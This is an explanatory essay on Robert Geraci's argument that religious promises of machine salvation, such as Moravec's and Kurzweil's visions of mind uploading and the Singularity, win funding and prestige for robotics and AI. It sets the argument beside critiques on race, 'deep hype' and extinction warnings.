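# Robert Geraci on how promises of machine salvation win robotics money, prestige and public support

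## What Geraci means by Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci is an American scholar of religion who studies what roboticists and artificial intelligence researchers write for the general public. His central claim is that the best-known of these writers promise a kind of salvation by machine, and that this promise brings their field money, public support and prestige. Prestige here means a public standing that researchers can turn into attention, influence or more money. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argues that the belief matters to science because it "promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI".

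"Apocalyptic AI" is Geraci's name for the belief that machines will become transcendently intelligent and that people will escape death through mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer or robot. Geraci uses "apocalyptic" as scholars of religion do, to refer to a revelation, usually a text in which God discloses how a bad world will give way to a good one, rather than in the everyday sense of a catastrophe. Apocalyptic AI is therefore a hope, and the term doesn't cover warnings that AI will wipe out humanity.

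The belief comes mainly from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) treats four of their books as the principal texts: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). All four are popular science books for non-technical readers. Moravec published first, with a 1978 essay in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, but Kurzweil reached a larger audience. *The Singularity Is Near* alone has sold 255,000 copies.

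Geraci taught at Manhattan College in New York when his book appeared and now holds a chair at Knox College in Illinois. He came to robots more or less by luck. He told the website TheoFantastique, in *Robert Geraci*, that he wanted to write a dissertation on religion, science and art, so he had to choose one religion, one science and some artists. He chose Christianity and robotics, the latter because it looked like fun. In a 2026 podcast interview, Hunger for Wholeness' *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he recalled finding immortality and the resurrection of the dead in roboticists' books and thinking that the dissertation was writing itself.

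### The ancient pattern and its modern match

Geraci draws on ancient Jewish texts (1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch) and Christian ones (Revelation and Paul's letters). In *Apocalyptic AI*, a journal article that shares its main title with the later book, Geraci (2008) identifies three features of early apocalyptic belief: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. These beliefs rest on a division of reality into two opposed parts, which Geraci's later work treats as a separate element. In the apocalyptic story, evil forces make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat those forces and found a kingdom free of evil. Human beings are tainted by sin and cannot enter as they are, so God will give them glorified, angelic bodies in which to live for ever. Believers consider the outcome certain because God has already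 ordained it.

Geraci finds each of these parts in Moravec and Kurzweil. For them, the division is between the mind, which matters, and the body, which holds it back. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil calls our "version 1.0 biological bodies" frail and complains that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than electronic circuits. Moravec is harsher in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*. He argues that protein is a poor building material away from Earth, that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, and that even a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

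Having such a body leads to alienation. People learn slowly and forget quickly, and what they learned dies with them. Moravec writes in *Mind Children* that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of personal death. Geraci describes the mood of these authors as despair, which seems too strong for some of the pages he cites. When Kurzweil describes the body's failings, for example, he sounds more annoyed than despairing.

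In Moravec's version, the new world comes in two stages. First, robots take over the work and people retire in comfort to something like the tribal villages that suit their instincts. Later, machine intelligence spreads through space and turns matter into thought, leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought", as he writes in *Robot*. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* calls this the "Mind Fire". Geraci compares the sequence to Revelation, in which Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Kurzweil's equivalent of the final stage is the last of the six epochs into which he divides the history of the universe, when intelligence saturates matter and the universe "wakes up".

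Uploading provides the purified bodies. An uploaded mind might live in a robot at first, but Kurzweil remarks in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Moravec suggests in both his books that future minds with enough computing power could also simulate the dead so closely that they would, in effect, live again.

Geraci acknowledges that Apocalyptic AI has no God. Evolution, first biological and then technological, takes the place of God's plan in the older religious story. Moravec and Kurzweil still use religious language, however. Moravec describes intelligent robots as children "built in our image and likeness", which closely echoes Genesis, and Kurzweil writes of a "spiritual quest" and the need for a new religion. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that he thinks both men chose such language on purpose. He tried to ask Moravec about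 it during a summer in Pittsburgh, but Moravec replied by email that he was too busy making it happen to have a conversation.

Apocalyptic AI does not match the ancient texts perfectly. Those texts offer rescue to the faithful, whereas Moravec expects biological humanity to fade away and says this does not much alarm him. He hopes to save minds and what they know. Kurzweil calls the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian" and says people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living for ever. Geraci also includes authors who depart further from the pattern, such as the British engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

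Geraci also thinks Moravec and Kurzweil inherited this pattern from a culture shaped by Christianity, whatever their own beliefs. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where he finds that religion and robotics mix differently. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Neither example makes salvation depend on leaving the body. These examples suggest that robotics can attract religious ideas without becoming apocalyptic, but a few cases are weak evidence for a claim about two whole cultures.

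These ideas belong to a wider movement called transhumanism, which holds that people can and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and weak memory. Geraci regards it as a religion. Many transhumanists reject the label, but Prisco (2010), a transhumanist whose essays Geraci discusses, accepts it in *Book Review* and objects only to the emphasis on mind against body.

### Why Moravec and Kurzweil expect it

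Both authors base their predictions on how fast computers improve and on a view about what a person is, rather than asking readers to take the future on faith.

Moravec estimates the brain's computing speed from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eyeball. The retina sends results to the brain along about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about ten results a second. Computer vision programs need at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions, or one billion, per second, roughly the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the late 1980s. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chooses a multiplier between these two figures, 10,000, and arrives at ten trillion instructions per second for a human brain.

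He then estimates how long computers will take to get there. He calculates that the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century, or by half about every two years. A typical desk computer was a million times less powerful than the brain. A million is a thousand times a thousand, so personal computers should close the gap in forty years, and supercomputers in a little over twenty.

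This estimate covers only hardware, and Moravec knew that a mind would also need software. He expected the software to come from robotics, which he thought would retrace the evolution of animal intelligence one ability at a time. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, added that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. If so, hardware progress is a fair guide to progress in AI as a whole. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, accordingly expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

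Kurzweil's version is bolder because he thinks the rate of growth is itself growing. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reported that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, so the stages get shorter. In *The Six Epochs*, he applies this law to all technology. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

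People miss this, he says, because exponential growth is hard to notice until very late. He gives the example of a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake.

The curve ends in the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted an AI that can do everything a human being can in 2029, and the Singularity in 2045. His figures for computer speed are measurements, but the Singularity depends on his claim that all technology obeys the same law, which is an extrapolation.

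Faster machines could save people from death only if people could move into them. In a scenario Moravec describes for how this might happen, a robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one, able to think a thousand times faster and to store backup copies.

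In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec gives two answers to whether the patient survives the operation. On the "body identity" view, a person is the stuff of a particular body, so the operation kills the patient and creates an impersonator. On the "pattern identity" view, which Moravec holds, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He compares a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books contain it and survives until the last copy is gone. Two running copies of a person would start out as the same person and become different people as their experiences diverged. He thinks destroying one of them immediately would be no great loss, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

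Moravec admits that this has "clear dualistic implications". On his account, mind arises wholly from matter but can leave any particular piece of matter behind. This concession helps Geraci, because his comparison with the ancient texts needs a mind that can separate from its body.

Geraci writes that for both Moravec and Kurzweil a replica would be as good as the original, but this summary suits Moravec much better than Kurzweil. An essay in Kurzweil (2020), a collection celebrating fifteen years of *The Singularity Is Near*, reaches no such conclusion. In it, Kurzweil agrees that the atoms of his body change constantly and that only a pattern persists, like the shape of water rushing past rocks in a stream. He then imagines someone copying him in his sleep and announcing in the morning that the old body is no longer needed. "I may beg to differ," he writes, since the copy would not be him.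 Gradual replacement seems to him to end the same way, yet ordinary life already replaces his matter gradually, so he leaves the puzzle open.

### A claim about effects

Geraci takes no side on whether the promises will come true. In the blog post *unending publicity*, Geraci (2011) explains that his writings are not generally meant to judge how likely they are, and in 2026 he was still "on the fence" about superintelligence. He holds that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape how the public and governments think about robots. Evidence about readers, officials and budgets would help test his claim about funding. The success or failure of Kurzweil's forecasts would not, because a prophecy's truth does not determine whether it raises money.

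Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* has five chapters. The first describes the religious parallels, and the second, "Laboratory Apocalypse", contains the argument about funding. The third covers the belief's place in the online world Second Life, the fourth its place in debates about machine consciousness and robot rights, and the fifth the implications for the study of religion and science.

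## How salvation stories are said to help roboticists

Geraci argues that popular science books help robotics win money. In his account, the books draw authority from an old hope of salvation, and people outside the field learn about robotics from them. This gives the field prestige, which makes spending on it look worthwhile. He set out part of this argument in the chapter *Cultural prestige* (2007), whose subtitle describes popular robotics as a "religion-science hybrid". The fuller version is in his book's chapter "Laboratory Apocalypse". Prisco reports that much of that chapter is about Moravec.

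### From books to budgets

Religion is one of two sources of authority for Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. Geraci argues that both men use the Bible's themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority". Readers who grew up in a Christian culture already know the outline of the salvation story and don't need persuading that escape from death matters.

The other source is science. In a July 2011 blog post about a forthcoming book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, Geraci wrote that it is often hard to tell whether science fiction or popular science gives the truer picture of the future. He thought a Neal Stephenson novel might help politicians as much as Drexler would, but only popular science can claim the "scientific prestige" that gets policy experts to listen. A roboticist at a leading university who describes eternal life inside a computer seems to be making a forecast,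 even when novelists describe the same thing as fiction.

Few people read robotics papers, so most people learn about the field from these books, from journalists who have read them, or from novels that borrow their ideas. The novels are often gloomy. In one by Cory Doctorow, mind uploading is the key to a murder plot at a Disney theme park. But Geraci thinks even the gloomy novels make the promises familiar and comfortable. The books also have little competition, because few other roboticists write for the public. Geraci complained on his blog in August 2011 that most of those who do say little more than that the world will be magical, and then "pass a tin cup".

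Geraci says the field gains prestige from this, meaning that outsiders think more highly of robotics as a whole. Sociologists might speak of cultural capital, but that term usually covers the knowledge, tastes and qualifications that a person can trade for social position. These books present robotics as the science that will decide what happens to the human species, rather than as a branch of engineering that makes factory arms.

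Finally, Geraci argues that a public that discusses robotics in these books' terms also accepts their reasons for funding it, whether with public or private money. The reasoning is presumably that if a technology might abolish death, even a small chance of success could justify a large budget. An official could also support funding without believing in uploading, as long as the field has come to sound important.

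Salvation stories plausibly help robotics win support, but some of the influence probably runs the other way. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci recalled that Moravec's first audience was science fiction fans and a few technology enthusiasts, and that "serious" roboticists largely ignored him. The ideas spread over the following decades, as the internet and mobile phones arrived and science fiction took over popular culture. On that account, successful technology helped spread the stories, so if support for robotics and the stories' popularity rose together, that would not show which had caused the other.

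### A summer at the Robotics Institute

Geraci looked for the stories' effect on roboticists during a summer as a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had made his career. His method was ethnographic, meaning he spent time among the people he was studying and talked to them.

Hans Moravec, the person Geraci most wanted to meet, had already left. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, a curriculum vitae, Moravec co-founded Seegrid in 2003 to commercialise his robotics work. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that after Moravec turned down a meeting by email, a colleague of Moravec's suggested going to his workplace at eleven at night, because he would certainly be there and would never stop talking once he started. Geraci felt that a man who says he is busy should be left alone, so his account of Moravec's motives rests on Moravec's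 writings and on what other people said about him.

Many people at the institute told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions. Quite a few of the older faculty knew Moravec or had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, though quite a few had come across the same promises in science fiction. Geraci finds it odd that the apocalyptic imagination has such a low profile "despite permeating many robotics communities". A simpler reading is that most of these roboticists had heard of the ideas and weren't very interested. He doesn't report anyone at the institute invoking the ideas when asking for money.

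Geraci also concedes that Western robotics research for the most part "does not and cannot depend" on the religious promises. Faith in uploading doesn't help someone build a firefighting robot or a six-legged robot for schools. IT World Canada described a retreat at which 40 of the institute's researchers each had to propose a useful robot that someone could build within five years. The proposals thus appealed to usefulness, on a timetable that a sponsor could check. One researcher proposed a robot that could be flushed down a toilet to inspect sewer pipes, another a disposable aircraft that a forest ranger could send to look at suspicious smoke, and a third a robot chef.

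The concession does not refute Geraci, because his claim is about why people value robotics and pay for it, not how engineers build robots. A sewer robot could be funded from a budget that grew because officials were excited about something grander. But for that to happen, the money that grand promises attract must also reach ordinary laboratories. There are also good reasons to fund a sewer robot apart from any grand promise, so it might have received the same grant if Moravec had never written a book.

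Moravec's company is probably the clearest small example of the first three steps. *You, Robot* (Walter, 2005) profiled him for Scientific American. Its summary began with his prediction that humans will download their minds into computers, then presented his new firm as the start of a journey "from warehouse drones to robo sapiens". Start-ups that make warehouse vehicles seldom get such attention, and Moravec's predictions are presumably part of the reason this one did. The profile doesn't show that the predictions influenced any investor.

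### What the hobbyists had read

Geraci also surveyed robot hobbyists, whom he recruited through the website robots.net "and elsewhere". Thirty per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, and Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. Since many of these hobbyists said they knew the field well, he concludes that the two men clearly have a way to influence how such people see robotics.

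His article gives no sample size, which makes the figure hard to use. With a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way for 50 replies and about three for 1,000. But this sample was not random, because people chose whether to answer, and those who enjoy reading about robots may have been more likely to do so. The survey also counted readers, whether or not they believed what they read.

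Seven in ten robot enthusiasts had read none of these books, though Geraci treats the 30 per cent who had as a high figure. The share of the general public who have read any must be far smaller. If the books shape what the public thinks of robotics, they must do so mostly indirectly, so the press coverage matters more to his argument than the survey does.

Geraci suspects that belief in the Singularity is more common among AI researchers than among roboticists. He relies partly on the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who wrote that Singularity books are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookshops. Lanier is a fierce critic of the idea, and his comparison was not based on a count. Geraci has somewhat firmer evidence from philosophy, where a society for the study of machines and minds held conference sessions on the Singularity in 2007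 and 2009.

### The engineers' magazine

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. The magazine went to more than 385,000 professionals, so the Singularity was getting attention within the technical world. Geraci calls the report "further proof" of the growing significance of Apocalyptic AI.

Geraci acknowledges that most of the contributors were sceptical. He counts two who opposed all talk of a Singularity, the science writer John Horgan and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, and four more who thought it enormously premature, among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks. By his count, only two essays advanced faith in it, one by the economist Robin Hanson and one by Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist whose 1993 essay launched the modern idea. Hanson's may not belong in that group.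 Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), which carried the magazine's one-line summaries, describes his article as a warning that cheap machines of merely human intelligence could put people out of work.

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction that sets out IEEE Spectrum's own position, Glenn Zorpette accuses believers of specious reasoning and a flawed grasp of neuroscience. He finds it suspicious that they expect immortality to arrive just in time for them. "This has all gone on too long," he writes, complaining of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles" in the science press. He says the editors looked for contributors who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly taken a side.

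Geraci replies that the editors must have thought the topic worthy of scientific debate, or they would not have run the report. He takes this to show that scientists and engineers take the movement seriously. He is about half right. Zorpette admits that "a lot of smart people" accept some version of the Singularity, and editors would not commission a set of articles against an idea that no one held. Zorpette's complaint about credulous journalism is better evidence for Geraci than the report itself, because Zorpette is a critic of the movement.

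But people also debunk ideas because they are popular and wrong. If praise and ridicule both count as influence, only silence could be evidence against Geraci's claim, which makes it too easy to satisfy. It would be better to separate attention from prestige. The report shows that Apocalyptic AI had plenty of attention by 2008, but the idea's standing probably fell among the engineers who read the report.

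The sceptics also raise a problem for the first step of the chain. In an article quoted in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), Horgan calls the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeats the joke that it is "the rapture for nerds". He sees the same resemblance to religion as Geraci but treats it as a reason to dismiss the idea. So salvation themes seem to lend authority only among readers who don't notice or don't mind them. Geraci's claim that the sacred elements in recent Western technology are usually "camouflaged" partly answers this problem. But Kurzweil camouflages very little, which may be why he does better with general audiences than with engineers.

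Even hostile coverage might help robotics, though Geraci does not suggest this. Zorpette rejects the idea that uploading will arrive in time for anyone now alive, but he also promises that computers will become "stupendously powerful" and merge with biology. Kurzweil's more extravagant prophecies can make this large promise look moderate, and moderate promises are probably easier to fund.

### Kurzweil in magazines and on film

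Most of Geraci's evidence from the general press concerns Kurzweil. By 2010 Kurzweil had received favourable coverage in The New York Times and had written for The Christian Science Monitor. Rolling Stone profiled him in February 2009, and the Chicago Tribune promptly quoted the profile. A documentary about him, *Transcendent Man*, was one of 24 films that the Tribeca Film Festival in New York accepted that year from more than 2,200 entries. Advance tickets sold out before the general public could buy them. Kurzweil also made a film of *The Singularity Is Near*, which a festival in Sonoma, California, accepted in 2010.

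Kushner's (2009) Rolling Stone profile, *When Humans & Machines Merge*, reports that Kurzweil gave about 60 talks a year for as much as $30,000 each, and another 20 by beaming a holographic image of himself to distant stages. When he spoke to computer scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the auditorium was standing room only. Bill Gates called him the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. Kushner also quotes critics of the Singularity. Lanier calls it a new religion and "a particularly kooky one", and the philosopher John Searle calls it "demonstrably bullshit" but thrilling.

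Kurzweil's prestige clearly earned him money, up to $1.8 million a year if every in-person talk had earned the top fee. This supports Geraci's claim only if some of the benefit also reached robotics and AI as fields, and the coverage gives reasons to doubt that much of it did. In January 2011 Geraci complained that a ten-page essay on the Singularity by the science writer Carl Zimmer named Kurzweil a dozen times or more and never mentioned Moravec, even though Moravec was the professional roboticist and, in Geraci's view, Kurzweil had built on his work. If writers could overlook Moravec, they could easily overlook the people designing sewer robots.

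The profiles also suggest that Kurzweil's standing as an engineer came first. Time lists 39 patents, 19 honorary doctorates and the National Medal of Technology before it turns to his career as a futurist. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told Kushner that he was very impressed by Kurzweil's work on speech recognition and music synthesis but had a "wait-and-see reaction" to some of the predictions. Zorpette gives a similar explanation for the credulous press, saying that editors can run Singularity stories without losing their self-respect because some believers have done impressive things in other fields. Newsweek's *I, Robot* (2009) attributes Kurzweil's persuasiveness to his calm, pleasant and soft-spoken manner.

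Geraci would accept some of this, since he had already argued in his 2008 article that popular robotics gives apocalyptic ideas scientific authority. But his claim about funding also requires that apocalyptic ideas give robotics prestige, and the press coverage is much weaker evidence for that.

The article most useful to Geraci's argument may be a critical one, Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. It warns readers against sharing the beliefs of "hi-tech moguls" and names some of Kurzweil's admirers, including Bill Gates, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and Peter Diamandis of the X PRIZE Foundation, which promotes space travel. A few admirers with that much money could matter more to a research field than a sold-out cinema audience.

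### Strategy or side effect

When Geraci says that people "use" salvation stories, it is unclear whether he means they do so deliberately. He seems to be describing a sales technique when he writes that popular authors use salvation themes to give their books authority, or that scientists promise magic and ask for money. But in the same article where he discusses "cultural authority", he also praises the "intellectual honesty" with which these authors advance their spiritual claims. He is even less definite in *A Hydra-Logical Approach* (2020), where he compares mixtures of religion, science and technology to a many-headed monster whose heads may move together "purposively or not".

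A writer might choose religious language deliberately, hope to win converts with it, or use it to raise money for a field. The evidence for these intentions is uneven. There is good evidence that the choice of language is deliberate. Geraci finds biblical allusions throughout Moravec's *Robot*, and Kurzweil posed for a picture in *The Singularity Is Near* wearing a sandwich board like an end-times preacher. There is fair evidence that some of these writers want converts. Geraci thinks evangelism was clearly the purpose of Kurzweil's film. Robert Ettinger, who came up with the idea of freezing the dead for later revival, wrote that he hoped poets and novelists would help to "create a more active demand" for superhuman life.

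There is little evidence that anyone told these stories to fund robotics. Kushner reports that some of Kurzweil's colleagues privately wonder whether he believes his own predictions. His habits suggest that he does. He was taking 150 pills a day in the hope of living until the Singularity, and he keeps 50 boxes of his late father's belongings and plans to bring him back to life. He also sells longevity supplements, so he can believe his predictions and make money from them too, but selling supplements doesn't show that he made the predictions to fund robotics.

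Visions can also lead to money without anyone planning it. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, asks how the believers "have gotten away with it" and finds an answer in how large research projects work. An electronics engineer and a physiologist who collaborate have to trust each other's claims because they cannot check them. Each would be sceptical of an extravagant claim from within their own discipline, but both want to believe that their contributions will add up to something remarkable. As a result, he writes, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". This can happen without popular books or a hope of heaven. It is a rival to Geraci's explanation and possibly a supplement to it, because either could account for the grand visions in a funding proposal.

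Geraci's own fieldwork counts against a deliberate strategy by roboticists as a group, since people do not campaign on claims they have never discussed. The fieldwork is compatible with an unplanned benefit, in which a few sincere authors make the field famous and colleagues who ignore their books also benefit.

Geraci does not advise roboticists to tell salvation stories. In *Martial bliss*, an article about war in popular robotics books, Geraci (2011) argues that a just future requires people to get beyond apocalyptic language. He wants social scientists and humanists to work with scientists on an ethics for robots that puts human welfare ahead of the robots' own.

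## Other accounts of what these stories do

Geraci argues that salvation stories win support for robotics by making the field look important. Other writers agree that the stories have effects but disagree about who benefits. Some also think religion has little to do with it.

### Race and empire

In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali (2019) argues that Apocalyptic AI helps to maintain white dominance. Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University in Britain, starts from a gap in Geraci's book, which names ethnicity, gender and class among the things a full study would connect with its subject but sets most of them aside. When Geraci writes that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks whom "our" refers to.

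Ali's own argument begins with what he calls "White Crisis", the anxiety that spreads among white people when others challenge their dominance. He finds it in alarmed books from 1920 and 2017, and he reads Donald Trump's first election and the Brexit vote as responses to it. He argues that European thought long treated Europeans as fully human and everyone else as something less, and that as other people contest this division, transhumanism moves the line upwards, making the old elite more than human and everyone else merely human. Ali calls this repeated redrawing "algorithmic racism". The phrase usually refers to software that treats races unequally, but he uses the algorithm as a metaphor for a repeated procedure.

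Ali also thinks Geraci tells only part of the religious history. Geraci discusses Islamic alchemy as a source of ideas about artificial people but says little about Muslims as the enemy in medieval Christian prophecy. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist. Several scholars treat Joachim's scheme of three historical ages as an ancestor of modern technological prophecy. By Ali's account, Columbus held Joachim's views and hoped to free Jerusalem from the infidels.

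The charge of omission is fair, but the larger claim is harder to support. Most of the leading believers may well be white Western men, as Ali says, but that doesn't show what the belief does. He would need evidence that racial anxiety draws people to the belief, or that the belief changes who holds power. Ali is more careful than his title suggests. He says White Crisis contributes to transhumanism but isn't its only cause, and he allows that the strategy may be "merely rhetorical".

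Ali's account and Geraci's could both be true, since a story could bring money to robotics and also help those in power keep it. Geraci welcomed the critique when he helped introduce the journal symposium in which it appeared, and accepted that he had missed the history and politics of race and colonialism. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) later takes up part of the subject. He begins by saying that the study of religion "arose as a tool of empire", but he applies the lesson mainly to how people should treat intelligent robots, if any ever exist, rather than to the people Ali was worried about.

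In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) asks who would be saved. Mind uploading and escape to other planets would go to those who could pay for them. A promise of salvation for humanity could then win public support for something most of the public would never receive.

### Hype without heaven

Researchers who study technological hype, the exaggerated promises that win support for a technology, can explain much of this without religion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work people can do.

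Ordinary hype is short-lived. A company promises something soon, investors rush in for fear of missing out, and disappointment often follows. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that "deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. He counts nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

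Vagueness helps AGI attract investors. A narrowly defined product, such as a new insulin, can clearly fail, and its makers then struggle to recover. AGI has no such fixed purpose, so an investor who wants to cure diseases and one who wants military advantage can both back it. Even the definition is flexible. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI using a threshold of $100 billion in profits.

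Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined things that scientists and companies describe in technical language, so that audiences don't recognise them as fiction. Geraci similarly argues that prophecy has more authority in popular science than in novels. But Geraci studies writers of books for general readers, whereas the main storytellers in Belsunces Gonçalves's account are executives and venture capitalists.

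The same uncertainty can shape regulation. Promoters can say that AGI is close, so rules must not slow it down, and that nobody can predict its effects, so only its builders know enough to guide it. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who warned the US Senate about AI's dangers in May 2023. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offered an identity and financial system for the world that AI would create, so he was selling a remedy for a problem that OpenAI was working to produce.

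Belsunces Gonçalves remarks that belief in AGI is "not unlike faith", but his explanation, which he calls deep hype, doesn't depend on the comparison. For Geraci, the story persuades people because its outline is familiar and its ending certain, whereas in deep hype it persuades them because so much is left open. Kurzweil fits Geraci's account better because he names years and sticks to them, while the AI companies fit deep hype better. SoftBank, a Japanese company, led OpenAI's large funding round in April 2025, and hope of profit explains that at least as well as the influence of apocalyptic religion does.

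Like Geraci's theory, this one is weak because it can fit almost any evidence. A forecast that AGI is near creates urgency, and a forecast that it is distant lets promoters avoid accountability, so both count as deep hype. Its evidence is mostly what AGI's leaders have said and written, which doesn't show why investors paid. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically infeasible and almost entirely speculative, but AI progress has overtaken that part of his argument. That progress has also given investors a plainer motive, because they can now fund systems that people already use.

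### Warnings of extinction

Several recent writers think that warnings of human extinction, which Geraci's term leaves out, now bring the influence that promises of heaven once did.

Thelot directly compares extinction warnings to religious stories of apocalypse. In his account, the warnings follow the same course from a flawed world to a perfect one, with a superintelligent machine as the threat and the researcher who makes it safe as the rescuer. He concludes that this resemblance makes the warnings less relevant to policy and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. Geraci draws no such conclusion about the promises of machine salvation, and he is right not to. The many failed predictions of the end of the world are little evidence of whether a particular machine is dangerous.

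The claim about influence has stronger support. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) reports that existential risk studies, the academic study of threats to humanity's survival, gained institutions, public attention and technology companies' money in the first two decades of this century. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that warnings about such threats resemble hype because they combine enormous stakes with limited time to act, which attracts the media. They add that prominent advocates gain political power and venture capital.

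Bareis and colleagues have better evidence about politics than about money. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. But the researchers mainly reviewed 81 academic papers for the assumptions behind AI extinction scenarios, and such a review cannot show who received funds or why.

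In *Strange Stability*, Matias discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name about nuclear experts in the Cold War. In Wilson's account, some of these experts gained money and power by advising the government, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons makers in private. Matias wonders whether well-funded people who tell frightening stories about future AI want a similar arrangement. He admits that he and other independent scientists are also making "a financial argument" when they call for outside testing of AI, since someone would have to pay the testers. If every side would gain from winning the argument, one side's gain doesn't make its warning false.

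Many people who warn of extinction would reply that they believe what they say and are asking for limits on their own field. There is good evidence that they are asking for limits. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The signatories of that appeal and a later statement on extinction included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the later statement, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. The governor rejected it. People who only wanted more money for AI would be unlikely to ask for a pause and legal liability.

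The reply works well against the accusation of salesmanship but less well against the claim about influence, because sincere people can gain influence too. Some signatories, including Altman and Elon Musk, also had their own AI businesses, and an investor might take a warning that a product could end the world as a sign that it is powerful. Where the money goes also matters, because a grant to study how to prevent a catastrophe supports Geraci's claim only if the warnings help AI research more generally.

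Some writers combine the warning and the promise in a single view. Grba points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include both human extinction and humanity's failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, permanently giving up advanced technology would itself be a catastrophe. A reader who accepts this has reason both to pay for safety and to keep building.

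### Support without the Christian story

If robots can win public support in places where few people expect Christian salvation, the promise of heaven may matter less than Geraci's American evidence suggests. Much of the material for this objection comes from Geraci's own work.

Geraci links Japanese people's acceptance of robots to Shinto and Buddhism. In Shinto, trees, rivers and things people make have kami, a spiritual power that deserves reverence. He quotes the roboticist Minoru Asada, who thinks this is why Japanese people see a robot as "a friend or partner" rather than a machine. In 1928, Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it. On this account, people can welcome a robot because it already has a place in a sacred world, without anyone promising that it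 will abolish death.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Masahiro Mori's remark about robots and the Buddha-nature gives robots a part in Buddhism's own history of salvation, though Mori doubts that anyone can be sure a robot will become conscious. Late twentieth-century writers also shaped much of what people now call Shinto's ancient love of nature. A factory owner who invited a priest to bless a robot had presumably already decided to buy it. Geraci calls the work on Japan tentative first steps that need considerably more data.

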